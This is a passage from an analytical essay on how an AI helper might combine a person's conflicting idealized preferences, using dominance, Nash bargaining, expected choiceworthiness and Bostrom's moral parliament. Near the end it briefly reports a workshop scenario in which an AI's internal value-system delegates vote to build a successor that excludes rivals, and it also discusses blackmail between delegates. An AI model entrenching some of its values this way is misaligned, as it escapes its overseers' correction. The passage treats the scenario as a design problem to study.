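Levi's deeper complaint is that dominance ignores strength of preference. With either version of B, E1 ranks the options A, B, S, C from best to worst, and E2 ranks them C, B, S, A. Dominance depends only on these rankings, so it treats a good compromise and a poor one alike. Levi also argues that nobody should judge an option admissible if no permissible evaluation makes it best, just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible.

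The strength of this point depends on what the helper knows. Levi points out that if the permissible set contains every ranking consistent with the preferences that all the extrapolations share, the options that come first in at least one ranking are exactly the ones that dominance permits. So if the helper knows only the order in which E1 and E2 rank the offers, dominance is the best it can do. If it has also measured their preferences with lotteries, which the numbers in Nadia's table require, dominance ignores information that would exclude a poor compromise.

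### When dominance and E-admissibility coincide

Every E-admissible option passes the dominance test, because if some permissible function ranks x first, no alternative can be better than x according to all the permissible functions. But an option can pass the dominance test without being E-admissible, as Schervish and colleagues illustrate with two gambles and a safe option. The options' payoffs in two possible states match the utilities of A, C and the second version of B for E1 and E2. The probability of the first state can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. No option beats another across the whole range, so dominance permits all three, but E-admissibility excludes the safe one.

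The difference disappears if lotteries count as options. A fair coin toss between the gambles is worth 0.5 at every probability, so it beats the safe option's 0.4, and dominance then excludes the safe option too. Walley proved that the two rules permit exactly the same options if the set of options and the set of probabilities are both closed and convex. A closed set includes its own boundary, and a convex set of options contains every lottery among its members. Schervish and colleagues give a new proof, which also shows that whenever an option is not E-admissible, some lottery among the E-admissible options is better at every permissible probability.

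The theorem applies to Nadia if E1 and E2 replace the two states. An option's payoffs in the states become its utilities for the extrapolations, and the probability of the first state becomes α. Expected utility across states is then a weighted average across extrapolations, and the proof works unchanged because it uses only the geometry of such averages. With finitely many extrapolations, the set of all their averages is closed and convex. The theorem therefore holds even if E1 and E2 are equally Nadia's, although only one state of the world can be actual. It also doesn't require a common unit of utility, as long as every α is included.

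Dominance and E-admissibility can disagree if the sets are not closed. Schervish and colleagues construct a case with three states in which the set of probabilities includes only part of its boundary. One option is not best at any permissible probability, but no lottery among the others beats it at all of them, so dominance permits it and E-admissibility does not. A helper might run into this problem with three or more extrapolations if it ruled out some limiting averages and kept others.

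Excluding both α = 0 and α = 1 can have a sensible effect. Suppose someone offers Nadia an improved research post worth 1 to E1 and 0.2 to E2. The original post is just as good for E1, so it survives dominance as defined above, and it is E-admissible at α = 1. Walley would exclude it, because he also rejects an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The helper gets the same result by requiring α to be strictly between 0 and 1, which gives each extrapolation some weight.

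Walley thinks it reasonable to assume that lotteries among the options are available, in which case his rule and Levi's rarely differ in practice. Levi replies that such cases are the exception, because if every lottery were always available, nobody could face a choice between just two options. He is right about the general theory, but Nadia's helper can toss a coin before the offers lapse and accept whichever post comes up. If Nadia would object to settling her career by chance, u1 and u2 are incomplete, and the helper cannot count the toss as worth 0.5 to each extrapolation. Otherwise, choosing the second version of B is a mistake under both rules.

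### Levi's second-stage test of security

E-admissibility often leaves several options open, and Levi allows a second test to choose among them. In one such test, the helper picks the E-admissible option with the highest security level, which is the lowest value an option receives from any permissible function. With the first version of B and all the averages included, A and C have a security level of 0 and B has 0.7, so the test selects B. With the second version, B still has the highest security level of the three, at 0.4, but it is not E-admissible, and A and C tie at 0. If the helper can also use lotteries, the test selects the fair coin toss, which has a security level of 0.5.

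The order of the two tests affects the choice. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, whose theory Levi criticizes, maximize security without first requiring E-admissibility, so they would choose the mix in both versions. Walley would permit this choice but not require it. Levi treats security as a further feature of the options that an agent may care about, and he holds that it does not make the chosen option better than the other admissible ones. He leaves agents free to use a different second test, or none.

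Adding the security test makes choices even more sensitive to the menu. Suppose B is worth 0.4 and the clinic has not made an offer. A, the research post, and B are both E-admissible, and the test selects B, so the helper must reject A. If the clinic then makes its offer, B is no longer E-admissible and A becomes permissible, although nobody's opinion of A has changed. Levi accepts this as a consequence of acting under unresolved conflict.

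For one person's extrapolations, the test has a problem that does not arise in Levi's example, where all the payoffs are on one scale. To find an option's lowest value, the helper must compare a number from E1's scale with a number from E2's. If we add 10 to all of E1's utilities, E1's preferences stay the same, but every minimum now comes from E2. The security levels become 0 for the research post, 0.7 for the good version of the mix and 1 for the clinic, so the test selects the clinic.

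## Computing a Nash bargain among the extrapolations

Unlike Levi's security test, the standard rule in bargaining theory does not compare E1's numbers with E2's, and it usually selects one option or one lottery. To use it, Nadia's helper needs a weight for each delegate and a disagreement point, which is the utility each delegate is assigned if they reach no agreement.

The rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, whose paper *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) considers two people who could both gain by cooperating in more than one way. In one of its examples, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Under Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his own utility scale and Jack gains 5 on his, and no other swap gives a larger product of gains than 12 × 5 = 60. These figures do not mean that Bill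 did better than Jack, because each man's unit of utility is arbitrary.

### The procedure

For Nadia, the calculation has four steps:

1. List the options and all the lotteries among them, with the expected utility of each for E1 and E2.
2. Fix the disagreement point d = (d1, d2).
3. Discard every option or lottery that gives either delegate less than its disagreement utility.
4. From what remains, choose the x that maximizes (u1(x) − d1)^p1 × (u2(x) − d2)^p2, where p1 and p2 are the delegates' weights.

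Nash assumed that the two parties were equally skilled at bargaining, so his formula has no exponents. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the weighted version because they want a moral theory's influence to grow with a person's credence in it. With more than two delegates, the product has one factor per delegate.

The third step applies to a lottery as a whole, so an option that fails the step by itself can still be one of the lottery's prizes if the lottery's expected utility is high enough for both delegates.

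The helper could choose d in several ways. If failure to agree would leave Nadia in her present job, then d = (0.3, 0.3), and the first version of the part-time mix gives these results:

| Option or lottery | Gain for E1 | Gain for E2 | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: research post | 0.7 | −0.3 | discarded |
| B: part-time mix | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| C: clinic | −0.3 | 0.7 | discarded |
| Fair coin toss between A and C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
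| S: present job | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the bargain is B. The exponents of 1/2 only take the square root of each product, which leaves the order unchanged.

B is also the answer for a wide range of unequal weights. Suppose the helper replaces B with a lottery that gives a small chance t of the research post and otherwise gives B. E1's gain rises from 0.4 by 0.3t, and E2's falls from 0.4 by 0.7t. Because both start from the same gain, the weighted product rises only if 0.3 × p1 is greater than 0.7 × p2, which requires p1 to be above 0.7. Similarly, a small chance of the clinic helps only if p1 is below 0.3. So the helper only needs grounds for thinking that E1's weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found the same range for options with these utilities when d is (0, 0).

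If E1's weight is 0.9, the bargain is a lottery. The helper must maximize

(0.4 + 0.3t)^0.9 × (0.4 − 0.7t)^0.1,

and the maximum is at t = 8/21. Nadia would get the research post with a probability of about 38 per cent and the mix with a probability of about 62 per cent, for expected utilities of about (0.81, 0.43).

The second version of the mix, worth 0.4 to each delegate, gives each a gain of only 0.1. The product is 0.01, which is lower than the product for the coin toss between A and C. But if the helper rules out lotteries, only B and S remain after the third step, and the bargain is B even in its poor version, as under unanimity.

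### Nash's axioms

Nash derived the product from a few conditions that any reasonable agreement should meet. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list four:

- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a delegate's utility function makes no difference to the agreement.
- Pareto optimality: no available alternative is better for one delegate and at least as good for all the others.
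- Symmetry: delegates in identical positions end up with equal utilities.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that would not have been chosen makes no difference.

We can check scale invariance in Nadia's case by multiplying all of E1's utilities by 10 and adding 5. The present job is then worth 8 to E1, the mix 12 and the coin toss 10. The product for the mix becomes 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and the product for the toss 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the mix still scores four times as much as the toss. The added 5 cancels when the helper subtracts d1, and the factor of 10 multiplies every product equally. With unequal weights, the common factor is 10^p1 instead of 10.

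Nadia's numbers can illustrate Nash's short proof that only the product rule satisfies all four conditions. If we measure gains from d and divide them by 0.4, which scale invariance allows, B is at (1, 1), S at (0, 0), A at (1.75, −0.75) and C at (−0.75, 1.75). No option's coordinates add up to more than 2, because if some point had a larger sum, a short step from (1, 1) towards it would give a product above 1, and B would not be the maximum.

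We can construct a larger menu that contains all these points, is symmetric between the two delegates, and has no point whose coordinates add up to more than 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality together require the agreement on that menu to be (1, 1). Nadia's actual menu is the larger one with some unchosen points removed, so by the fourth axiom the agreement must still be (1, 1), which is B.

The symmetry axiom applies only when the weights are equal. It suits Nadia's case, which gives no reason for unequal weights. Pareto optimality needs little defence, because the helper has no reason to pass over an option that one extrapolation prefers and the other doesn't mind. Only the fourth axiom is controversial.

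### The Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. To apply it, the helper first finds the highest utility each delegate could get without pushing the other below its disagreement utility. These two maxima form the ideal point, which is usually out of reach. The helper then draws a line from the disagreement point to the ideal point and takes the best available point on it.

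Suppose the options are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.5) and (0, 1), with d = (0, 0). Nash's rule chooses (0.8, 0.5), where the product of the utilities is highest, at 0.4. This gives the first delegate 80 per cent of its largest possible gain and the second 50 per cent. The ideal point is (1, 1), so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires equal utilities. It chooses a lottery with about a 77 per cent chance of (0.8, 0.5) and a 23 per cent chance of (0, 1), which is worth about 0.62 to each delegate.

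Both rules satisfy scale invariance and symmetry, and neither chooses an outcome when another would be better for both delegates. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* explains that the rules differ on Nash's fourth axiom, which Kalai and Smorodinsky replace with individual monotonicity. Suppose the menu expands so that, at every level of utility for E1, E2 can get at least as much as before, while E1's maximum utility stays the same. Individual monotonicity then requires that E2 not end up with less.

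Two changes to Nadia's menu show why no rule of this kind can satisfy both axioms. With the first version of the mix and d at (0, 0), both rules choose B.

In the first change, the family offers Nadia a deputy's job at the clinic instead of the manager's, and E2 values it at 0.8 instead of 1. Nash's rule still chooses B. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, E2's share falls because the most E2 could get has fallen. The new agreement is a lottery with about a 15 per cent chance of the research post, worth about 0.74 to E1 and 0.60 to E2. This agreement changes even though B is still available and neither rule would have chosen the clinic.

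In the second change, the manager's job is available again, and Nadia also gets an offer for a new research post worth 1 to E1 and 0.65 to E2. Nash's rule chooses the new post because its product, 0.65, is higher than B's, 0.49. E2's payoff drops from 0.7 to 0.65 even though the new offer only added to what it could get. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses a lottery worth 0.74 to each delegate, with about a 74 per cent chance of the new post and a 26 per cent chance of the clinic.

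Much of the case against the fourth axiom concerns fairness between people. *Bargaining and Justice* (1985) rejects the axiom while asking what bargaining theory can contribute to principles of justice. *Fair Bargains*, an article on Nash's theory and distributive justice, allows that the axiom may be a sensible test of rationality for one individual's choices but doubts that fair arbitration must obey it. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa also object that a party's aspirations may reasonably depend on the best outcome open to it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this objection has about as much merit for moral theories as for people.

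The case for the axiom looks stronger for Nadia than for a group. A person who ends up worse off when a new opportunity arises may fairly complain, but giving E2 less wrongs nobody. E2 also has no aspirations that the loss of an unchosen job could lower. If the helper chose the 74–26 lottery over the new research post, it would accept a one-in-four chance of the outcome E1 likes least to equalize two fractions. It is hard to see what Nadia would gain from the equality itself.

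The choice between the two rules matters less than these examples may suggest. Rachmilevitch notes that both rules give each of two equally weighted parties at least half of its largest possible gain. So neither rule can leave E1 or E2 with almost nothing if more was available to both.

### Scales, copies and small weights

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see it as an advantage of Nash's rule that it doesn't require comparing units between moral theories. Such comparisons are contested. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of absolutist deontology, which sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and scalar utilitarianism, which only ranks outcomes as better or worse. It is not obvious what a common scale for the two would measure.

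The same advantage applies to Nadia as long as E1 and E2 have no common unit of utility. If their shared past supplied a rough one, Nash's rule could not use it. Suppose the helper learned that E1 would be heartbroken to miss the research post, while E2 would be only mildly disappointed to miss the clinic. The helper could account for that only by adjusting the weights, which are supposed to measure something else.

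Another advantage of the rule, according to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, is that its result doesn't depend on how a theory is split. This also holds for identical copies of an extrapolation, but not always for near-copies.

Their third point concerns fanaticism, in which a theory with very little credence determines the decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. In their example, Heiyau is almost sure that insects cannot suffer, but because there are about 10^19 of them, she devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them. Nadia's case would be comparable if E2 had a weight of 0.01 and treated the clinic as a thousand times more important than anything at stake for E1. If the helper adds up weighted utilities on a common scale, the clinic scores 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and the research post scores 0.99, so the helper chooses the clinic. In Nash's product, the factor of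 a thousand raises every option's score in the same proportion, so it cannot affect the choice.

The resistance is only partial. Suppose there are just two options, a1, which the heavily weighted delegate prefers, and a2, which the lightly weighted one prefers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the rule nevertheless selects a2 outright if

p2/p1 > [(u1(a1) − u1(a2)) / (u1(a2) − d1)] × [(u2(a2) − d2) / (u2(a2) − u2(a1))].

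The first fraction is tiny if the heavily weighted delegate has far more to lose from disagreement than from conceding a2. For example, Nadia might have only the research post and the clinic to choose from, and be left unemployed if the delegates fail to agree. E2 rates unemployment at 0, no worse than the research post, but E1 rates it at −100. The right-hand side is then 1/100 × 1 = 0.01. With weights of 0.99 for E1 and 0.01 for E2, the left-hand side is 1/99, which is slightly larger, so the bargain is the clinic. E1 gets its less preferred option despite holding 99 per cent of the weight, because it has so much to lose from disagreement.

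A delegate with little weight may do well simply because the disagreement point suits it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention this less extreme failure without working it out, and it is probably the one to worry about in practice. Let d again be Nadia's present job, worth 0.3 to each delegate, and let the research post and the clinic be the only offers. The bargain then gives the research post a probability of 0.3 + 0.4 × p1, where p1 is E1's weight. If p1 is 0.99, that is about 70 per cent, so an extrapolation with a weight of 1 per cent gets a 30 per cent chance of the clinic. If d were (0, 0), the clinic's chance would be 1 per cent.

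If the weights are credences, the helper would be taking a 30 per cent risk for the sake of a version of Nadia who will almost certainly never exist. If both end points are equally hers, such lopsided weights would need another justification, and the problem should arise less often.

### Aversion to moral risk

Maximizing Nash's product is the same as maximizing the weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains:

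p1 log(u1(x) − d1) + p2 log(u2(x) − d2).

On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts for as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8. This means extra utility counts for less the more a delegate already has, so the rule tends to select options that give every delegate a fair amount.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe this as aversion to moral risk, and they use a small example to show what that means. Suppose two states of the world are equally likely, and two theories are equally credible and share a scale. Act a is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in one state, and 1 and 2 in the other. Act b is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in both states. The expected utilities are (1.5, 1.5) for a and (2, 1) for b. A weighted sum ranks the acts equally, but with d at (0, 0) Nash's product is 2.25 for a and 2 for b. The rule is averse to doing badly on one of the theories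 but not to ordinary chance, because each theory's utilities have already been averaged over the two states.

Whether "risk" is the right word for Nadia's case depends on why she has two extrapolations. If her reflection would lead to only one of them and the helper doesn't know which, favouring B is a kind of insurance against choosing the wrong one. If both are equally hers, there is no such mistake to insure against. The logarithm then represents only a preference for doing reasonably well by both extrapolations, which the helper can defend without a theory of risk.

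### The coin-toss objection

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main objection is that Nash's rule cannot distinguish a real compromise from a gamble with the same expected utilities. In their example, James has a fixed sum to give to charity. He has some credence in a view on which reducing poverty does vastly more good than helping animals, and some in a view on which the reverse is true. Many people in his position want to split the money, and Nash's rule appears to support this. If each view's utility is proportional to the money its own cause receives, and d is the worst-case point (the lowest utility available to each view), the rule recommends dividing the money in proportion to James's credences.

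But under the rule, splitting the money is only as good as a lottery that gives the whole sum to one cause or the other, with odds equal to his credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy to toss a coin for it. They conclude that either the money's value on the two views isn't proportional to the amount, or splitting only seems better than giving everything to one cause.

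Nash treated prospects with the same utilities as equivalent. He noted that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains. This can make sense for two people, since each has a real chance of winning and the loser can accept that the procedure was fair.

Within one person, a lottery can't be defended on the ground that the loser had a fair chance, because there is no separate person who loses. Suppose both extrapolations valued the part-time mix at exactly 0.5. Nash's rule would then be indifferent between the mix and a fair toss between A and C. Yet the mix would certainly give Nadia a life that both extrapolations find tolerable, while either result of the toss would give her a life that one of them rates lowest.

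When the mix is worth 0.5 to each extrapolation, however, each is by definition indifferent between the mix and the toss, so a helper who insisted on the mix would be acting on a preference that neither has. If Nadia would hate to have her career settled by a coin, the helper can add that to her utilities by treating "the research post, won by a toss" as a separate outcome worth 0.9 to E1, and doing the same with the clinic for E2. The toss would then be worth 0.45 to each, and Nash's rule would choose the mix.

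The reply doesn't help where the rule ranks a coin toss strictly above both of its results. With the second version of the mix and equal weights, the rule requires a fair toss between A and C and rejects choosing either directly, yet the helper ends up doing one of them once the coin lands. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that this conflicts with the independence condition of expected utility theory, which implies that a lottery between two equally good options is no better than either. They don't treat the conflict as an objection in itself, because any rule that isn't equivalent to maximizing an expected value must break some condition of that theory.

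For Nadia, it is harder to dismiss. Suppose the helper thinks E1 and E2 are equally likely to be where she would end up. Choosing A outright and tossing a coin each give a 50 per cent chance of matching her final values. The toss protects E2 only in that E2's expected utility is above 0.3 beforehand, and if the coin lands on A, E2 still gets 0.

Kaczmarek and colleagues, who defend their own bargaining theory, suggest one way to avoid randomizing. When the bargain is a lottery, the person does whatever has the highest probability of being selected. In Nadia's bargain with E1's weight at 0.9, the lottery of 38 per cent A and 62 per cent B would become B. With the poor mix and equal weights, A and C tie, and the helper may choose either. However, choosing this way removes the guarantee that no delegate does worse than the disagreement point, which was the reason for the lottery.

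### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare Nash's rule with the leading theory of moral uncertainty, on which a person should maximize expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness according to a moral theory is how strongly that theory supports it. For each option, the person multiplies its choiceworthiness according to each theory by her credence in that theory, then adds the results. She picks the option with the highest total. This method requires the theories' numbers to be on a common scale. A normalized version creates one by rescaling each theory's numbers so that some measure of their spread, such as the range or the standard deviation, is the same for every theory.

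Nadia's utilities already run from 0 to 1 for both extrapolations, so they are normalized by range. With d at her present job, the two rules compare as follows:

| Version of B | Weight on E1 | Nash's rule | Normalized expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | B | B |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 38% A, 62% B | A |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% A, 50% C | A, C or any lottery between them |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 66% A, 34% C | A |

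The rules are closely related. Rachmilevitch describes a family of bargaining rules with one adjustable parameter, all applied after rescaling each party's gains to run from 0 to 1. The family ranges from maximizing the sum of the rescaled gains to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, with Nash's rule in between. The further a rule is from the sum, the more priority it gives to whichever party is doing worse.

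Normalizing can let a hopeless option change which of the other options wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with a grant-maker who receives an application to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals. In Nadia's case, imagine an extra job offer worth −9 to E1 and 0 to E2. E1's utilities now span ten units. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 puts the research post at 1, the good version of the mix at 0.97 and the clinic at 0.9, so E1 seems hardly to care which of the three Nadia takes. With equal weights, the clinic now wins with 0.95, against 0.835 for the mix, because of an offer nobody would accept. Nash's rule has the same fault if d is the worst-case point over all the options, since the extra offer lowers it. Both rules avoid the problem if the helper first removes every option that some alternative beats for both delegates.

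Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, objects to normalized sums for a different reason. He studies agents with different goals in distant parts of the universe who might benefit from a joint compromise, and prefers a bargaining solution because a normalized sum can leave an agent worse off than no compromise would. This happens in the table when E1's weight is 0.9. The sum selects the research post and leaves E2 with 0, below the 0.3 it gets from Nadia's present job. Treutlein's agents would have reason to refuse such a deal, but E2 cannot refuse anything, so the objection is much weaker when the extrapolations all belong to one person.

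In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that Nash's rule is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. They object to the rule's attitude to moral risk and to the way its recommendations can depend on whether a person treats several choices as one problem or as many. They think the most plausible reason to resist their conclusion is fanaticism. In the version published in 2024, they leave open which approach is better.

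One argument for maximizing expected choiceworthiness is that people should treat moral uncertainty as they treat uncertainty about facts. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that when people are uncertain about facts, they can usually compare the possible outcomes on a common measure of value, such as money won or lost at a casino, while moral theories may not share such a measure. They also find it more attractive to look for the best compromise among moral theories than for the best gamble on which is true.

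If Nadia's reflection would end in one place, though we don't know which, the argument from facts applies to her fairly well, because that endpoint is a fact. Suppose the helper is 90 per cent confident in E1 and has reason to accept the two scales as comparable. By the standards Nadia will eventually hold, the research post then has an expected value of 0.9, and the Nash lottery about 0.78. If the helper chose the lottery, it would give up some of what it expects Nadia to value in order to honour a bargain between her and someone she will probably never become.

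If both end points are equally hers, the weights are not probabilities and the weighted sum is not an expected value, so the argument doesn't apply. The sum is then one more way to compromise, and it is harsh on the delegate with less weight. The case for Nash's rule is stronger here, particularly when a good intermediate option exists and the helper has no common unit. When the only intermediate option is poor, the rule still requires a coin toss, and the helper has no better reason to toss the coin than to choose A or C directly.

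## Voting, lotteries and dividing resources

Nash's rule calculates an agreement directly from the delegates' utilities. In a moral parliament, delegates negotiate and then vote. Whether they have any reason to negotiate depends on how the votes decide the outcome.

### From Bostrom's sketch to a procedure

Bostrom (2009) published the idea in *Moral uncertainty*, calling it a kind of metaphor that he and Toby Ord did not think was exactly correct. He imagined someone who gives 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. The utilitarian delegates are a minority, but they can trade influence on matters they consider minor for support on one they consider vital. The person might then give part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly.

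Under majority rule this trade would never happen, because 90 egoists out of 100 delegates don't need anyone's support. Bostrom therefore added what he called an "extra trick", in which the delegates believe that a lottery will settle the matter. Newberry and Ord developed the sketch into a procedure, using a method they call proportional chances voting:

1. Give each theory seats in proportion to its weight.
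2. Let the delegates negotiate. They may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.
3. Have each delegate cast one vote per motion, in the belief that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.
4. Choose the option with the most votes, without holding the lottery.

A bloc with 51 of the 100 seats now expects to lose 49 per cent of the time, so it has a reason to look for an option the others would also like. The last step prevents an option that almost everyone rejects from winning by luck.

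### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the procedure with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four moral views, which share 100 seats.

| View | Seats | Dinners it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only human welfare counts | 40 | pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs count too, but clams hardly matter | 30 | linguine |
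| Animal Welfare: pigs and clams both count | 10 | curry |
| No Pork: eating pork is always wrong | 20 | linguine or curry |

If Kira follows the view she finds most credible, she eats the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, since the views that allow it have a combined credence of 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie and ten strongly oppose the clams, but nobody strongly opposes the curry.

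That result is doubtful if the delegates vote only on dinner. Human Welfare's delegates rank the curry last and expect a 40 per cent chance of the pie without a deal, so a unanimous vote for curry would leave them worse off by their own standards. The ten Animal Welfare delegates can more easily win over No Pork's delegates, who don't mind whether Kira eats clams or lentils. The count would then be 40 for the pie, 30 for the linguine and 30 for the curry, and Kira would eat the pie even though 60 delegates strongly oppose it.

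The curry is more likely to win if the delegates can trade votes across several decisions. Human Welfare has little at stake in one meal, so it might give up its 40 votes in exchange for support on a decision it cares about more. Newberry and Ord allow such trades, but Nadia's helper has one decision to make before a deadline, so E1 and E2 may have nothing else to trade.

### Nadia's parliament

If E1 and E2 make no deal, E1's delegates vote for the research post (A) and E2's vote for the clinic (C). If E1 has weight p1 and E2 has weight p2, the delegates then expect utilities of p1 for E1 and p2 for E2. This is the random dictator point, which is what each side could expect if one delegate, drawn with probability equal to its weight, decided alone. Neither side will accept a compromise worth less to it than that.

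With equal weights, each delegate expects 0.5 without a deal. The good version of the part-time mix (B) is worth 0.7 to each, so both vote for it. The poor version is worth 0.4, so neither votes for it, and the votes split evenly between A and C. The helper then needs a way to break the tie. Neither delegate would vote for Nadia's present job, which is worth 0.3 to each, so she does not stay in it by default if they fail to agree.

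The deal on B works only if the delegates can bind themselves to it. If E2 votes for B as promised but E1 votes for A, then A and B have equal chances, which is worth 0.85 to E1 and 0.35 to E2. Each delegate does better by voting for its own favourite whatever the other does, but if both do so, each gets 0.5 instead of 0.7. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Because E1 and E2 are only models, the helper can assume that they keep their promises.

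With unequal weights, the delegates may agree to divide their votes between the good mix (B) and someone's favourite. Suppose they always reach a deal that they could not both improve on. If E1's weight is between 0.35 and 0.65, the mix gets the most votes under every such deal. Above 0.85, the research post always does. Between 0.65 and 0.85, the winner depends on which deal they make. At 0.75, for example, the research post could get anywhere from about 17 to 64 per cent of the votes, and the mix would get the rest. Newberry and Ord don't specify which deal the delegates would choose, so the helper would have to add a bargaining rule such as Nash's.

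Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises than maximizing expected choiceworthiness. They picture two extreme options joined by a straight line, as A and C are in Nadia's case. A weighted sum can never select a compromise below that line, and it selects one above the line only for a narrow range of weights. They suggest that some versions of the parliament could do better both above and below the line.

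In Nadia's case, their preferred version cannot select a compromise below the line, because the no-deal outcome lies on the line and any move below it would leave at least one delegate worse off. Above the line, its advantage is modest. With Nadia's utilities, the weighted sum selects the good mix when E1's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. The parliament might still select the mix at 0.8, but it might also reject it at 0.68.

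### Majority cycles

A third extrapolation, E3, can create a different problem. Suppose the part-time mix is not available, but a school abroad offers Nadia a teaching job. E3 cares most about working with people face to face. E2 prefers the remote research post to teaching abroad, because Nadia could do it from her home town. Each extrapolation has a third of the seats.

| Extrapolation | Best | Middle | Worst |
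|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | research | teaching | clinic |
| E2 | clinic | research | teaching |
| E3 | teaching | clinic | research |

Research beats teaching by two votes to one, teaching beats the clinic, and the clinic beats research. Newberry and Ord call this kind of cycle a major theoretical defect of the parliament. Negotiation can't prevent it when the delegates vote on only two options and have nothing else to trade.

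If the helper puts the jobs to a vote two at a time, the result depends on the order. The clinic wins if the first vote is between research and teaching, while research wins if the first vote is between teaching and the clinic. Bostrom conceded that his model has no rule for setting the agenda, in a comment reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. A single vote on all three jobs would not depend on order, but each job would get a third of the votes.

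Newberry and Ord think that avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting cycles. They cite Nick Beckstead, who showed that every approach to uncertainty about facts is either reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid, or inconsistent across choices in the way these votes are.

### Threats between delegates

Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates but had no full definition of it. Yudkowsky raised the same worry in the LessWrong discussion, and proportional chances voting makes the problem worse. Suppose Nadia might also end up unemployed, which is worth −100 to E1 and 0 to E2. E2 has one seat in 100, and threatens to vote for unemployment unless everyone votes for the clinic. If E2 carries out the threat, E1's expected utility is

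(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01.

The clinic is worth 0 to E1, so E1 gives in to a delegate with 1 per cent of the votes.

One commenter replied that delegates would not need to make concessions in response to such a threat if a lone vote could not affect the result. A majority threshold would ensure this, but it would also remove the larger bloc's reason to compromise. Another commenter suggested replacing intelligent delegates with a fixed algorithm for accepting deals.

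With two delegates, a simpler solution is for the helper to first remove every option that both like less than some alternative. To threaten E1, E2 must say it will vote for an option that both like less than E2's favourite, but the helper will already have removed any such option. In the example, the helper would remove unemployment, because both delegates prefer the clinic. With three delegates this may not be enough, because the third might like the threatened option, which would then stay available. In that case, the helper can require any delegate without a deal to vote for its own favourite.

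A delegate could also try to remove its rivals permanently. A participant in two workshops on AI safety described an AI that combines several value systems and votes on whether to build a successor representing only some of them. The workshop participants found no voting rule that reliably prevented this. Someone replied that the delegates might agree, before they knew whom such proposals would exclude, never to support them, but doubted that all the delegates would sign. Nadia's choice carries a mild version of this risk, since ten years of research may make her more like E1.

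### Split votes and deceived delegates

Kira's pork pie won because its opponents divided their votes, and near-copies of an extrapolation can divide theirs in the same way. Suppose ten variants of E1 have eight seats each, and each prefers a different research post. E2 has the remaining 20 seats and prefers the clinic. The clinic wins with 20 votes, although the other 80 delegates rank it last. Those 80 have no reason to unite behind one post, because they believe there is an 80 per cent chance that some research post will be chosen however they divide their votes. Newberry and Ord are right that splitting a theory into varieties does no harm if the varieties agree about the choice, but a slight disagreement can change the winner.

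Commenters suggested voting on two options at a time, which makes cycles possible again. They also suggested approval voting, in which delegates may support several options. Another proposal was to eliminate the weakest option in successive rounds and make the delegates forget earlier rounds, so that each round looks to them like a single lottery. In the example, the research posts would drop out until one remained, and it would beat the clinic by 80 votes to 20. This method seems to handle near-copies best of the three, though it adds another pretence.

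Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would eventually notice that nobody ever holds the lottery, but they think we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know. If E1 and E2 are short lists of utilities, the helper deceives no one by calculating what delegates with those utilities would agree to under one rule and then applying another. Detailed simulations of Nadia would be harder to fool, and fooling them might be wrong.

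A more serious problem is that a delegate may get less from a deal than it expected. If E1's weight is 0.9 and the good mix is available, E2 gives up its votes for the clinic in exchange for what it believes is a 14 to 33 per cent chance of the mix, but the research post wins. Newberry and Ord say that the device still protects minorities, but it does so only when a good compromise exists. If E1 has 51 per cent of the seats and the mix is poor, the delegates make no deal and Nadia gets the research post, as she would under majority rule.

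Another objection in the discussion was that the parliament can ignore how much is at stake. If one theory holds that option X is vastly worse than option Y, and a slightly more probable theory holds that X is a tiny bit better, the parliament chooses X. One reply was to let the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will arise, so that each can save its influence for what matters most to it. In Nadia's case, the objection applies only if E1 and E2 share a unit. If the helper had such a unit, that would be a reason to use a weighted sum instead.

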